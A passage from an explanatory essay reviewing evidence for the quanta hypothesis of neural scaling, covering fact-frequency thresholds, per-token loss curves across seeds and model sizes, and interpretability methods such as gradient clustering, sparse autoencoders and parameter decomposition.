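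The scoring could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose a model does each of two simple tasks correctly 85% of the time, independently. It passes the 80% threshold on both, but gets only 72% of the composite answers right. The composite task would therefore pass the threshold later even if practice on the simple tasks had no effect on learning it. Showing that a model needs to learn the simple tasks first would require removing them from the training data, as in the parity experiment, which is hard to do with capital letters.

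Another result suggests that chaining is a skill in its own right. Liu and colleagues extracted a function vector for each task, an average of internal activity that represents what the model is being asked to do. They then predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions fit well, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore share something that their parts lack, which would be expected if a model also has to learn to carry out two instructions in sequence.

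### Facts as a test of frequency

Facts are a fairer test than skills of how frequency affects learning. One person's birthplace is about as hard to remember as another's, and knowing one does not help a model learn the other. Researchers can also invent facts and control exactly how often a model sees them.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. They trained Pythia models on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text. Small models memorised almost none of the facts, but above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%.

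Raising the share of biographies had a similar effect. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters scored close to zero when biographies made up 30% of the text, but scored 80% when they made up 40%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it was not just an artefact of scoring exact answers. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when the model had to calculate the slope of a line through two points, a simple procedure that it could not memorise case by case.

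Longer training did not overcome the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 biographies that made up 20% of its training text, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Learning time was inversely proportional to the share of biographies only when that share was above 40%. Below 40%, learning time grew at least exponentially as the share fell. The formula κ/p cannot explain this because it leaves out competition for capacity within the network.

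Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating training as a packing problem. A model has a limited capacity of M bits. Using one bit to store part of a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to f, the frequency of the fact. Using it on web text also lowers the loss, but by less as the model grows. If the loss on web text is a constant plus A·M^(−α), one more bit lowers it by αA·M^(−(α+1)). For a small model, the average loss is lowest when all the capacity is used for web text. Once the model is large enough for that reduction to drop below f, the facts become worth storing. Because all the biographies were equally frequent, they became worth storing at the same model size, and accuracy jumped.

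The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is therefore

f ∝ M^(−(α+1))

The quantization model implies the same formula. The last quantum learned by a network with room for n quanta has a use frequency proportional to n^(−(α+1)), and n is proportional to the number of parameters. Gu and colleagues tested the formula by giving 100 groups of biographies different frequencies and finding, for each model size, the most frequent group on which accuracy was below 80%. The frequency of that group fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, while the exponent predicted from the loss on web text was 1.28. This means a model ten times as large could learn facts 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19 times.

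This is good quantitative support for a frequency cut-off that moves down the list as models grow. It does not show that frequency alone determines which skills are learned when skills take up different amounts of space. In a packing problem, the best items to take are those with the most value for their size, so a model can learn a rarer, compact skill instead of a more common, larger one. Gu and colleagues expect a scientific theory to have a different threshold from a simple biographical fact.

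They also changed how often facts appeared without changing the facts. In a mixture where the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, they deleted half of them at random and repeated the rest twice as often, keeping the total amount of biographical text the same. Accuracy over the full set, including the deleted people, rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, each one was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to nearly zero. The facts were no easier than before, so only their frequency can account for the change.

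### Frequency and model size in real training data

For real facts, researchers usually have to estimate frequency indirectly. Gu and colleagues used visits to Wikipedia pages to estimate it when they tested three families of open models. Larger models reliably knew less popular facts. The minimum popularity fell roughly as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They scored author, title, year and other details separately and fitted the formula

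quality = σ(a log₁₀ N + b log₁₀ S + c)

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a, b and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and between 74% and 94% within single families.

Recall improved gradually here, but there could still be a threshold for each fact, because each score averages over ten references and each reference combines several facts. If the facts on a topic vary widely in frequency, a falling frequency threshold would pass them at different points and produce a gradual curve. Smith and colleagues propose an explanation that includes such a threshold. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them in, so the facts interfere with one another,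 and the model can recall a fact only if its signal is stronger than this interference. Training on a fact more often strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference.

The number of publications on a topic is also a loose measure of frequency. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while quality was only about 0.08 higher on a topic with ten times as many publications. A tenfold increase in model size therefore matches an increase of several hundred times in publications, far more than the factor of 14 that Gu and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that a larger literature mostly contains more papers, rather than more mentions of each one.

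Studies that count facts in the training data also find a strong effect of frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the logarithm of a fact's frequency predicts whether an OLMo model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training and then strengthens. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed clearly on rare ones. This is what we would expect if all the models learn facts in roughly the same order, from most to least frequent, but some get further than others.

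Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) found a less tidy pattern in *LMEnt*. They trained 12 models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had marked every mention of more than 7 million people, places and other entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team" that a search for a name would miss. They could then look up which training steps included text that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a footballer and his club.

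Frequency mattered, but models also learned some types of relation faster than others, and they learned facts better when the text named both entities than when it referred to them indirectly. In the terms of Minniti and colleagues, an indirect mention makes a fact harder to learn at the same frequency, because the model first has to work out whom a word like "he" refers to.

The models also forgot facts during training, and they both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. They may have forgotten frequent facts more partly because they had learned more of them. In both versions of the quanta hypothesis, a network keeps every quantum it learns, so neither allows for forgetting. A fact that a model knows at one checkpoint but not at the next has no single learning time for either formula to predict.

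## Does the loss on single tokens fall in jumps?

The quanta hypothesis implies that networks learn each skill in a single step. Steps should therefore appear in per-token loss curves, which plot the loss on a particular token in one document against model size or training time. If predicting a token takes only one quantum, its loss should stay at a higher value b until the network learns that quantum, then drop to a lower value a and stay there. If every token were like this, with the same a and b, each token in a large body of text would have one of two losses, and scaling up would only move tokens from b to a. Multitask sparse parity comes close to this, with losses near 1 bit or near zero.

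If a token depends on several quanta, its loss should instead fall in several steps as networks grow. These steps should be visible only if the quanta are few and networks learn them at well-separated sizes. Many small steps look like a smooth slope, so only abrupt curves can help decide between the quanta hypothesis and gradual learning.

### Ten million tokens and seven models

Michaud and colleagues looked for such curves in 2023 with seven Pythia models, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back. The researchers recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens it had not seen in training. They calculated their parameter exponent α_N, about 0.083, from the average losses of the six smaller models, leaving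 out the largest because it did not fit the trend.

Losses close to zero were by far the most common across tokens, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens contributed little to the average, since one token at 7 bits adds as much as 140 tokens at 0.05 bits. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024. The distribution of losses changed over training much as it did with model size, with a growing share of tokens near zero.

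The distribution was not bimodal, because the unlearned tokens did not form a second peak. This rules out the simplest version of the model, in which every token is monogenic and has the same a and b. The loss on individual tokens could still fall in steps if those steps start and end at different heights. The irreducible loss also differs between tokens. For example, if a character's name could be any of a thousand equally likely names, its first mention has an irreducible loss of about 10 bits. Some of the tokens that dominate the average loss may therefore never improve, in which case they raise the average but don't contribute to its fall.

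Michaud and colleagues also inspected many loss curves for individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. More typically, it improved at several sizes, so they judged most tokens to be polygenic. They published extreme examples of both kinds and conceded that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta.

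Seven models are too few to show how abrupt a drop is. Each model had on average about 2.6 times as many parameters as the next smaller one. If the number of quanta grows in proportion to parameters, each would also have learned about 2.6 times as many quanta. A drop between two neighbouring models could come from one quantum, from dozens that all help predict the same token, or from a steep but continuous improvement.

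Performance can jump between model sizes without jumping during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares the two on tasks where performance seemed to jump at a certain model size. Within single training runs, the models learned these tasks gradually, although their scores fluctuated a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

### Drops that could be luck

Naomi Saphra, who worked with Zhao on the experiments with many random seeds, has objected that the apparent drops may be noise between runs. Each Pythia size is a separate training run with its own random starting weights, so when a larger model does much better on a token than the next smaller one, the cause could be either its size or chance.

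Many convincing examples can arise by chance when there are millions of tokens to choose from. Suppose the loss on a token does not depend on model size and only fluctuates from run to run. The three largest of seven models would still have the three lowest losses for about one token in 35. Among 10 million tokens, about 286,000 would therefore appear to improve between the fourth model and the fifth. Anyone looking for striking curves would pick the cleanest of these.

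Michaud and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2023 and suggested training several models of each size, with different seeds, to check whether their average loss falls smoothly. But a smooth average would not rule out jumps, because the share of models that have learned a quantum could rise gradually, as Zhao and colleagues observed on addition. Testing for jumps requires looking at how the losses of individual models are spread around the average.

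In his 2026 essay, Michaud ran this kind of check on several copies of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, trained from different seeds. Many of the apparent drops disappeared, but others remained. On the tokens where the drops disappeared, the copies had made partial progress, and the amount depended on the seed.

The partial progress is some evidence against the claim that these tokens are monogenic. If only one quantum were involved, each copy's loss should be near b or near a, so an intermediate loss suggests either several quanta or gradual learning. The drops that persisted are harder to attribute to luck, but we can't tell from them how common steps are.

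How a researcher selects tokens for such a check also affects what it can prove. If the tokens are those with the sharpest drops in one set of runs, many of the drops will look larger than they are by chance, and they will tend to shrink in new runs even where there is a real effect. The share of drops that reappear then describes only tokens with extreme curves, and could be quite different among ordinary tokens. A fairer estimate would come from fixing the selection rule in advance, applying it to one set of runs, and measuring the drops in another.

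A wider check is now possible with existing models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) studies how far independently trained models of the same size converge. It uses PolyPythia, an extension of the Pythia family with ten such models per size.

### The same tokens in repeated training runs

Loss can be measured at finer intervals over training time than over model size, because researchers can save hundreds of checkpoints from a single run. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tracked a million tokens through five training runs of an English language model. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. This is good evidence that many sudden changes over training time are not noise, but it doesn't show whether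 drops between model sizes are equally reproducible.

More frequent tokens reached lower losses, did so earlier, varied less between runs and were less likely to be forgotten. Gottesman and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. The two measurements need not agree, because a common token such as "the" is useful in many contexts, while a frequent fact may still depend on one association.

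Chang and colleagues describe learning overall as partly gradual, despite the sudden changes. The models first learned to predict from short, common sequences of tokens, then slowly refined their predictions for rarer ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, went further and tried to rebuild the average loss curve from the curves of single tokens. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and fitted the loss on each validation token with an S-shaped curve:

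ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ [1 − σ((t − t₀)/w)]

Here t is the training step, σ rises from 0 to 1, and Δ is the size of the drop. The drop is centred on t₀, which they call the token's learning time, and w determines its width. The loss takes about 4.4w steps to go from 10% to 90% of the way down. The fit also allowed Δ to be negative, for tokens whose loss rose.

In the examples Wang and colleagues compared across three runs, the loss on a given token fell at similar times and along similar curves. Different tokens improved at very different times, and the number learned at each stage fell off roughly as a power law. When they aligned the drops in loss by learning time, the average shape was nearly the same for tokens learned early and late.

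They then replaced each token's drop with this average shape but kept its learning time. The sum still closely matched the rate at which the real average loss fell. They attribute the power law mainly to when tokens improve, and hardly at all to the shape of each drop.

The same method worked when they varied data or model size instead of training time. For data, they used 50 runs of a smaller model on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. For model size, they used 60 runs of models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. These 60 runs cover a much narrower range of sizes than the seven Pythia models, so they show far more detail within that range.

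This is the largest study of per-token loss curves so far, and it supports the general picture that many local improvements add up to a smooth average. It is weaker evidence that each improvement is a jump. An S-shaped curve with an adjustable width can fit a slow decline as well as a sudden drop, and the fit gives a learning time in either case. The curve also has only one main drop, so a token with three separate improvements still gets a single learning time. Wang and colleagues use the curve as a simple way to locate the main drop in noisy data and don't claim that the loss truly follows it.

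The typical drop was also modest, with a median Δ of about 0.8. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the probability of the right token slightly more than doubled, for example from 10% to 23%. That looks too small to be the difference between lacking a skill and having it. It would fit a polygenic token on which one quantum helps more than the others, or a gradual improvement that happens to be fastest at one point.

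The constant shape of the drops is hard to explain with the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, in which a skill that takes ten times as long to learn should also have a drop ten times as wide. If late drops in language models are really no wider than early ones, rare skills start forming later but form just as fast as common ones. Their drops would then be more abrupt, relative to their learning time, than the model predicts.

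Both frequency and difficulty seem to affect the order of learning. The model learned common tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context earlier than those that needed a long one. It learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first and tokens from code last. However, a token's frequency is only a rough guide to how often the skills needed to predict it are used, because predicting one common token can depend on many rare skills.

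Wang and colleagues separated the effects of frequency and difficulty in an artificial task, where a small transformer worked out arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. All the lengths were equally frequent in training, yet the model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. The average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. So the shape of the average curve depends on the mixture of problems, but in this task their difficulty determined the order in which the model learned them.

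The researchers also used learning times to choose training data. From step 2,000, they trained a model with 290 million parameters on a mixture with more of the documents whose tokens were due to improve by step 3,800. Its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This shows that learning times are useful for choosing data, but it is not evidence for jumps over gradual learning. In another experiment, they predicted each document's loss with a smooth power law, used those predictions to choose data, and got a speed-up of about 12%.

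### Searching for drops inside smooth curves

If most tokens are polygenic, their loss curves are poorly suited to identifying single quanta. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed POLCA, a method that splits the loss on each token into several curves.

A network's parameters can be pictured as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and training moves this point. POLCA divides each movement into components along a set of perpendicular directions. To a first approximation, the component along direction b changes the loss on token x by

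(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

A small correction accounts for the curvature of the loss. Adding up these changes in loss over training gives one curve per token and direction. If movement along one direction lowered the loss on a token by 0.3 nats while movement along another raised it by 0.3, the ordinary loss curve would be flat, but POLCA would show both changes.

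The researchers chose directions in which the average loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints, and discarded those that did not lower the average loss over training. For each remaining direction, they grouped tokens whose loss curves along it had similar shapes. They reasoned that tokens that improve together along the same direction probably rely on the same newly learned skill. Other researchers, including Michaud and colleagues, have grouped tokens by the gradients of a finished model, but POLCA uses the history of training.

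Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit in the answer, because the curves differed between positions. It did not separate the tokens that involved a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. About half of the tens and hundreds digits in such sums involve a carry, so this is close to what chance would give. With POLCA, one group consisted almost entirely of carries.

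| How the researchers split the loss | Share of carries in the purest group | Share of groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No split (ordinary loss) | 51% | 0% |
| By individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Along directions of high curvature (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

A late breakthrough begins after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off. The high share of late breakthroughs under POLCA suggests that networks continue to learn particular skills after the average loss flattens. But the measure finds the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a fairly smooth curve has such a moment, so it shows when a change happens without testing how abrupt it is. The result also depends on the choice of directions. Random directions separated carries from other tokens quite well, yet revealed few late breakthroughs.

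The same method found groups in a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the average loss, 22 had at least one group that the researchers could describe with simple grammatical patterns. One group was predictions of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss changed smoothly. When the researchers grouped tokens by ordinary loss, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

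This gives supporters of the quanta hypothesis a way to look for hidden steps instead of assuming that a smooth curve contains them. The evidence is still preliminary. Both models had only three layers, and the method requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which makes it hard to apply to large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that a single direction may mix several concepts, so a drop along one direction doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned one quantum.

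The loss moved in opposite directions on some of the groups. When it fell on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun, as in "Paris, the capital", it rose on similar phrases with other functions, such as continuing a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises. In the original hypothesis, learning a quantum lowers the loss on some tokens without changing it on the rest, so the hypothesis does not allow for this kind of competition.

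*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports such conflicts on a wider scale. After an early stage of training, the average loss begins to fall more slowly, and from then on rising loss on some tokens increasingly cancels out falling loss on others. The paper also finds that the loss on individual tokens changes close to linearly along a single parameter update, so a jump in a per-token curve must result from many small updates, as in the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues.

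### What hundreds of copies could show

Discrete learning can make copies of a network fall into separate groups by performance. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 random seeds for each setting. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. The test sentences had different answers under the two rules. Copies with three layers had accuracies around 70%, without separating into groups. With six layers, most copies scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer copies also formed separate groups in loss.

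These test sentences differed from the training data, and each copy learned one of two rules that fit the training examples equally well. Ordinary text may rarely fit two rules equally well. The average training losses of Zhao's retrained language models formed a single group.

But the smooth spread of the average loss does not show that the losses on single tokens are spread smoothly, because an average over many tokens would look like this even if the loss on each token had only two possible values. Suppose that each of 10,000 tokens independently has an equal chance of a loss of 2 or 6 bits. The average would then be between 3.96 and 4.04 bits in about 95% of copies.

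Michaud's 2026 essay proposes what he calls a weak quanta hypothesis and a test on single tokens. Researchers would train hundreds of copies of a model from different seeds and check whether their losses on a given token cluster at a few values. Clustering would be evidence of discrete learning even if the copies had learned different quanta or learned them in a different order, so passing the test doesn't require both QH1 and QH2 to hold. If learning is gradual, the losses should instead form a single hump that shifts as models grow.

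Ten copies per model size are often too few for this. If 5% of copies have learned a quantum, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has it, whereas about 15 of 300 copies should have it. The losses also will not separate at a model size where all the copies have learned the quantum or none has.

The test would work best on tokens that depend on few quanta. Suppose a token has a loss of 6 bits without either of two quanta, one of which lowers the loss by 1 bit and the other by 2. Its loss could then be 6, 5, 4 or 3 bits, and four clusters would be visible if other differences between copies were small. With ten quanta there could be 1,024 different losses, too close together to distinguish from a continuous spread. Clusters on many tokens would therefore be strong evidence for discrete learning, but a single hump could mean either that a token depends on many quanta or that networks learn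 to predict it gradually.

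## Can the quanta be found inside a trained model?

If a network's skills are separate modules, researchers should be able to find them. They could then list the quanta, count how often the network uses each one, and compare the counts with the power law in QH3. Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt in 2023. Other researchers have since developed better tools for breaking networks into their components, mostly for reasons unrelated to scaling.

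### Grouping tokens by their gradients

The 2023 method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), sorts tokens by which parts of the network their predictions depend on. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how much that loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the network uses the same module to predict two tokens, their gradients may be similar for that module's weights and close to zero elsewhere, while the gradients may hardly overlap if it uses different modules.

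The method has six steps:

1. Choose tokens on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats, which means that it gave the right token a probability above 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and Michaud and colleagues suspected that well-predicted tokens are more often monogenic.
2. Drop tokens that the model could predict by copying, meaning those that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the document.
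3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each remaining token, using only the weights in the attention layers and the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between them.
4. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
5. Multiply every pair of gradients together to get the cosine of the angle θ between them, and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − θ/180°. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
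6. Apply spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that treats the similarities as links between tokens and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to other groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

Step 2 removes tokens that can be predicted by the induction mechanism, the best-known candidate for a quantum. Michaud and colleagues dropped these tokens partly because they are so common that they might have made other skills harder to find. But early experiments had also shown that QDG did not group them well.

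This is probably because a gradient depends on the output as well as the mechanism that produced it. The training algorithm computes a gradient by starting from the error in the output probabilities and working backwards through the network. Two predictions of "the" can therefore have similar gradients even if the network made them in different ways. Copying "the" and copying "Dursley" can also have different gradients despite using the same mechanism. The researchers left out the weights that convert tokens into numbers and back, in part because those weights may reveal more about inputs and outputs than about computation. But the error still passes through the output weights before reaching every other layer.

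QDG also places each token in exactly one group, so it treats every token as monogenic. Michaud and colleagues called this assumption likely unrealistic.

### Number sequences, line breaks and "Once upon a time"

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" used QDG with the smallest Pythia model to sort 10,000 tokens from The Pile into 400 groups, averaging 25 tokens each. Many groups had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, which meant predicting many different tokens by the same rule. In another, it predicted line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Most groups each contained predictions of just one token, usually made for a common reason. Other groups were trivial or had no clear theme.

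The researchers also tried QDG on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a". Others contained predictions of commas after phrases such as "A few moments later", or of the quotation marks that open a character's speech. In a more interesting group, the model had to choose the right noun from earlier in the story, such as the door that a boy had wanted to open.

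So gradients do carry information about what a model is doing. But the groups are not evidence that its skills are discrete, because spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user requests, in this case 400. If the gradients varied continuously, the algorithm would still divide them into 400 groups, and many of those would look coherent.

### Estimating how often the model uses each skill

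If each group corresponds to one quantum, its size is an estimate of how often that quantum is used. Michaud and colleagues sorted the groups by size and plotted size against rank on log-log axes. They had measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, which implies a slope of about −1.08. They did not know the right number of groups, so they tried many, drew a curve for each, and measured the slope of the envelope, the outer edge of the curves. It was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

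"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" puts the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction but also with very different ones. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means that α is between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about five times as many parameters if α is 0.44, and about 34 million times as many if it is 0.04.

The sample is also small for ranks this high. If α is 0.083, a random sample of 10,000 tokens should contain about five that use the hundredth quantum and less than one that uses the thousandth. The sample was also not random, because the researchers kept only well-predicted tokens and removed those that copying could explain. The group sizes therefore estimate how often skills occur among the remaining tokens, rather than in all the training text.

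The researchers tested QDG on multitask sparse parity, where the correct answer is known. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on the 500-subtask version with α = 0.4, where the true slope is −1.4. They then applied QDG to 10,000 samples that the network had learned to answer. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the measured slope was about −1.1, which would imply an α of 0.1 instead of 0.4.

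Each sample in this task does depend on only one quantum, so that assumption cannot explain the error. The error of 0.3 is larger than the difference between −1.24 and −1.08, and in the opposite direction. If QDG flattened the slope by the same amount for Pythia, the true slope would be about −1.5, much further from the prediction. There is no particular reason to expect the same bias in both cases, but the check does not support assuming that the bias is small.

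The figure of 0.2 comes from a simulation. Michaud and colleagues generated artificial gradients for 1,000 subtasks by giving each one a random direction and adding noise to its samples. They chose the amount of noise and the number of dimensions so that the resulting curves resembled those from the language model. When they varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5, the slope of the envelope generally followed it, with errors of around 0.2. The reliability of this estimate depends on how closely the simulated gradients resemble real ones.

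A slope near −1 would not be surprising even if networks had no quanta. Most groups contained predictions of one particular token, so their sizes partly reflect how common those tokens are, and word frequencies already follow Zipf's law. QDG is useful for suggesting skills to study, but the slope it measures is little evidence for QH3.

### Features in a network's activations

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a smaller network that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a text. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and closely approximates any activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. Several features can be active on one token, so the method does not require tokens to be monogenic.

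Larger dictionaries contain rarer concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger dictionaries had features for more of the chemical elements, and whether an element had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above roughly one divided by the number of features in use. This threshold resembles the frequency cut-off in the quantization model.

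However, only the dictionary grew in this experiment, while Claude stayed the same. The result shows that sparse autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, which parallels the quantization model in a different kind of network. It does not show the order in which Claude learned these concepts.

Features also make poor units for counting. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that they can split, so they do not give a canonical way of dividing a model into reusable mechanisms. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate features for the letters and the digits. If quanta were dictionary features, the number of quanta in a model would increase whenever someone trained a larger dictionary.

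Some concepts do not divide naturally into separate directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), which Michaud co-wrote, found that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A dictionary can cover a circle with seven directions, or with 50 that each respond to a narrower arc. Using 50 gives a more accurate approximation but reveals no new concept.

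A feature is also different from a skill. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that finding a feature does not reveal which weights create or use it. A feature for the end of a line would show that a model keeps track of line length, but not how.

### How a model decides to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Anthropic researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles line length when it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The same skill had appeared as a QDG group in the smallest Pythia model, which is much smaller than Haiku.

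Predicting a line break is harder than it looks. Suppose earlier lines in a document are at most 60 characters long and the current line has 55. The word "the" fits because it needs four more characters, counting the space, but "skill" needs six, so the line has to end. The model has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. Because it receives tokens, not characters, it also has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths.

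The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder covers this curve with features that each respond to an overlapping range of counts. Some attention heads then twist the curve to line up with the curve for the maximum width, which lets them detect when the line is almost full. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the next word so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

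The researchers confirmed this account by changing the representations and observing the effect on the model's predictions. They also inserted character sequences that disrupted the count and caused the model to misjudge the end of the line.

This is encouraging for QDG, because one of its groups matches a skill with an identifiable mechanism in another model. But it is unclear how many quanta the mechanism contains. The whole skill could be one quantum, or there could be separate quanta for counting characters, inferring the line width and comparing the two. The comparison also requires a guess at the next word, which may depend on anything the model knows. The character count varies along a curve, so it does not fit well with the idea of a skill that is either present or absent. The study examined a finished model and left open whether the skill had formed all at once.

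### Dividing up the weights

Activations show what a network represents, but its skills are stored in its weights. In January 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides the weights into components. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* explains, the components must add up to the original network, and only the few that contribute most to a prediction are active on each example. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses smaller components and trains a separate function to estimate which ones are needed for each example.

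Both methods come much closer than QDG to the original idea of a quantum as a module inside the network, and they allow a prediction to use many components at once. They also need a rule for choosing among decompositions, since there are many ways to write a set of weights as a sum. For example, a layer that passes on two inputs unchanged can be described as one component that copies the first input and another that copies the second, or as one component that handles the inputs' sum and another that handles their difference. If only one input is non-zero at a time, the first description needs one component per example and the second needs both, so parameter decomposition selects the first.

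In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Earlier work had found induction heads in a toy transformer and decomposed one layer of GPT-2 small. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern of inputs and produces one pattern of outputs.

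VPD also has a stricter test of whether the model needs a subcomponent. The output must stay nearly the same whichever combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents is removed, wholly or partly. A weaker test could miss two subcomponents whose effects on the output cancel, because removing both changes nothing, even though removing either one alone would change the prediction. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training an algorithm searches for the ones that change the output most.

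The method allowed for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position. Counting each subcomponent as a quantum would imply extreme polygenicity, with a typical token depending on about 200 quanta, but a subcomponent is smaller than most mechanisms. An induction head, for example, needs separate weights for attending to a token and for copying it. Bushnaq and colleagues had a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components but rarely used it, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

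The subcomponents account for much of the model's behaviour, but not all of it:

| Active parts of the decomposition | Loss | Share of its training after which the original model was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the necessary ones | 2.94 | 12% |

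Running only the subcomponents that the method identifies as necessary gives a model no better than the original was after an eighth of its training. According to the quanta hypothesis, the rest of the training went into learning rarer skills, so the decomposition may be losing many of them, though the average loss cannot show which tokens got worse. A search over combinations of subcomponents also broke the decomposition. After 20 search steps the output was still fairly close to the original, but after 160 it was completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think that a good decomposition has to survive every attack, but they have no exact standard for how much it should survive.

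They traced how subcomponents work together to choose between gendered pronouns and to close brackets, and edited some by hand to change how the model predicted emotions. They also found that single subcomponents in the attention layers often spanned several heads. If that is typical, individual attention heads are the wrong units to treat as candidate quanta.

A decomposition like this could allow a better test of QH3 than QDG does, because it gives every subcomponent a use frequency without forcing each token into a single group. However, VPD adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that are active often, to encourage splitting them into simpler ones. The penalty affects the frequencies that such a test would measure, so it could be partly responsible for a power law. The decomposition also describes a finished model, and would have to be repeated on many checkpoints to show whether the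 subcomponents form suddenly.

### Decomposing larger models

Cao and colleagues tried VPD on bigger models in September 2026, with poor results. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. To test whether the components had a recognisable meaning, they gave a language model four passages on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

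| Model | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

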